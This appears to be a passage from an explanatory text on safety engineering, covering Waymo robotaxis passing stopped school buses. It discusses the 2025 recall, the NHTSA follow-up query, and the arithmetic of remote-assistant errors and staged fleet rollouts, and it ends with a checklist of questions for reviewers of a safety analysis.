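Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The recall, filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 cars.

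That autumn, the school district in Austin counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had done so. Blad reports that by late January the district had counted 23 violations, including some after the recall, and was repeating its request. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Any that happened before 20 August must have had a different cause from the one in the filing.

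On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed it, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

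The November correction could not have prevented this violation, because it changed how the car weighs blocking a priority vehicle against waiting for a school bus. The car was right to ask for help, but one wrong answer was enough to send it past the bus. A safer design would keep the car waiting after a "yes" and require a second person to confirm a "no". Suppose the cars ask about 200 active school buses a week, and assistants wrongly answer "no" in one case in 200, causing one violation a week. If a second person answered independently, there would be one violation every 200 weeks. The real benefit would be smaller, because two people who watch the same unclear video can easily make the same mistake.

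NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 to find out whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its…*. The query covers 2,895 cars. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to identify what caused these later incidents.

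Cars kept passing buses after the correction, but it may still have made these incidents less frequent. The period after the correction is much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the two months before the correction and 18 in the nine school months since. Then 60 per cent of the incidents came after it, even though the monthly rate fell from six to two.

Waymo responded that it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but not every violation leads to a citation, and the first known case, in September 2025, did not. Schools also close for the summer, which reduces encounters with school buses. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a better measure. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its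 cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 2,000 encounters a week, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean two violations a week.

### Watching the fleet

A gradual release limits the damage if an update introduces a new error. Suppose the error occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving and each car drives ten hours a day. A group of 40 cars would need 75 days to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering the error at least once, while 400 cars would need about a week. A small first group can therefore reveal common errors, but the team cannot treat a week without errors in 40 cars as evidence about rare errors.

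The team should decide before the release what result would make it stop. If an indicator normally averages two events a month, six or more would occur by chance in about one month in 60. With 50 such independent indicators, nearly one a month would reach that level by chance, so the team should respond by investigating. But it should restrict driving immediately after even a single event that could have killed someone. The team also needs sources outside the company, such as bus cameras and police reports, because its own software may not detect an event that it handled wrongly. The collision after a police officer's stop signal is a possible example, if the software had already stopped tracking the officer.

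### Questions for a reviewer

A team can complete an analysis only for a particular software version, vehicle and operational design domain. A change to any of them reopens the parts that depend on it. These questions help a reviewer judge whether the team can close the analysis for now:

1. Could two engineers look at the same recording and agree on whether the component broke its requirement?
2. Did different people or methods produce the list of possible errors independently, and how much did their lists overlap?
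3. When did testing last reveal a kind of error that was not on the list?
4. Which conditions in the operational design domain have too few independent encounters to support a claim?
5. Did the team test the important errors in closed loop, with the planner that the car will use?
6. For each dangerous error, which experiment could have disproved the suspected cause?
7. Does each measure address that cause, and what protects people if the measure fails?
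8. Does the risk estimate count whole encounters, and did the team measure how often its safeguards fail together?
9. Which errors did the change introduce, and who decided that they were acceptable?
10. How often had the team already used the data for the final test?
11. Which event on the road would reopen the analysis, who would notice it, and where would the cars stop driving in the meantime?
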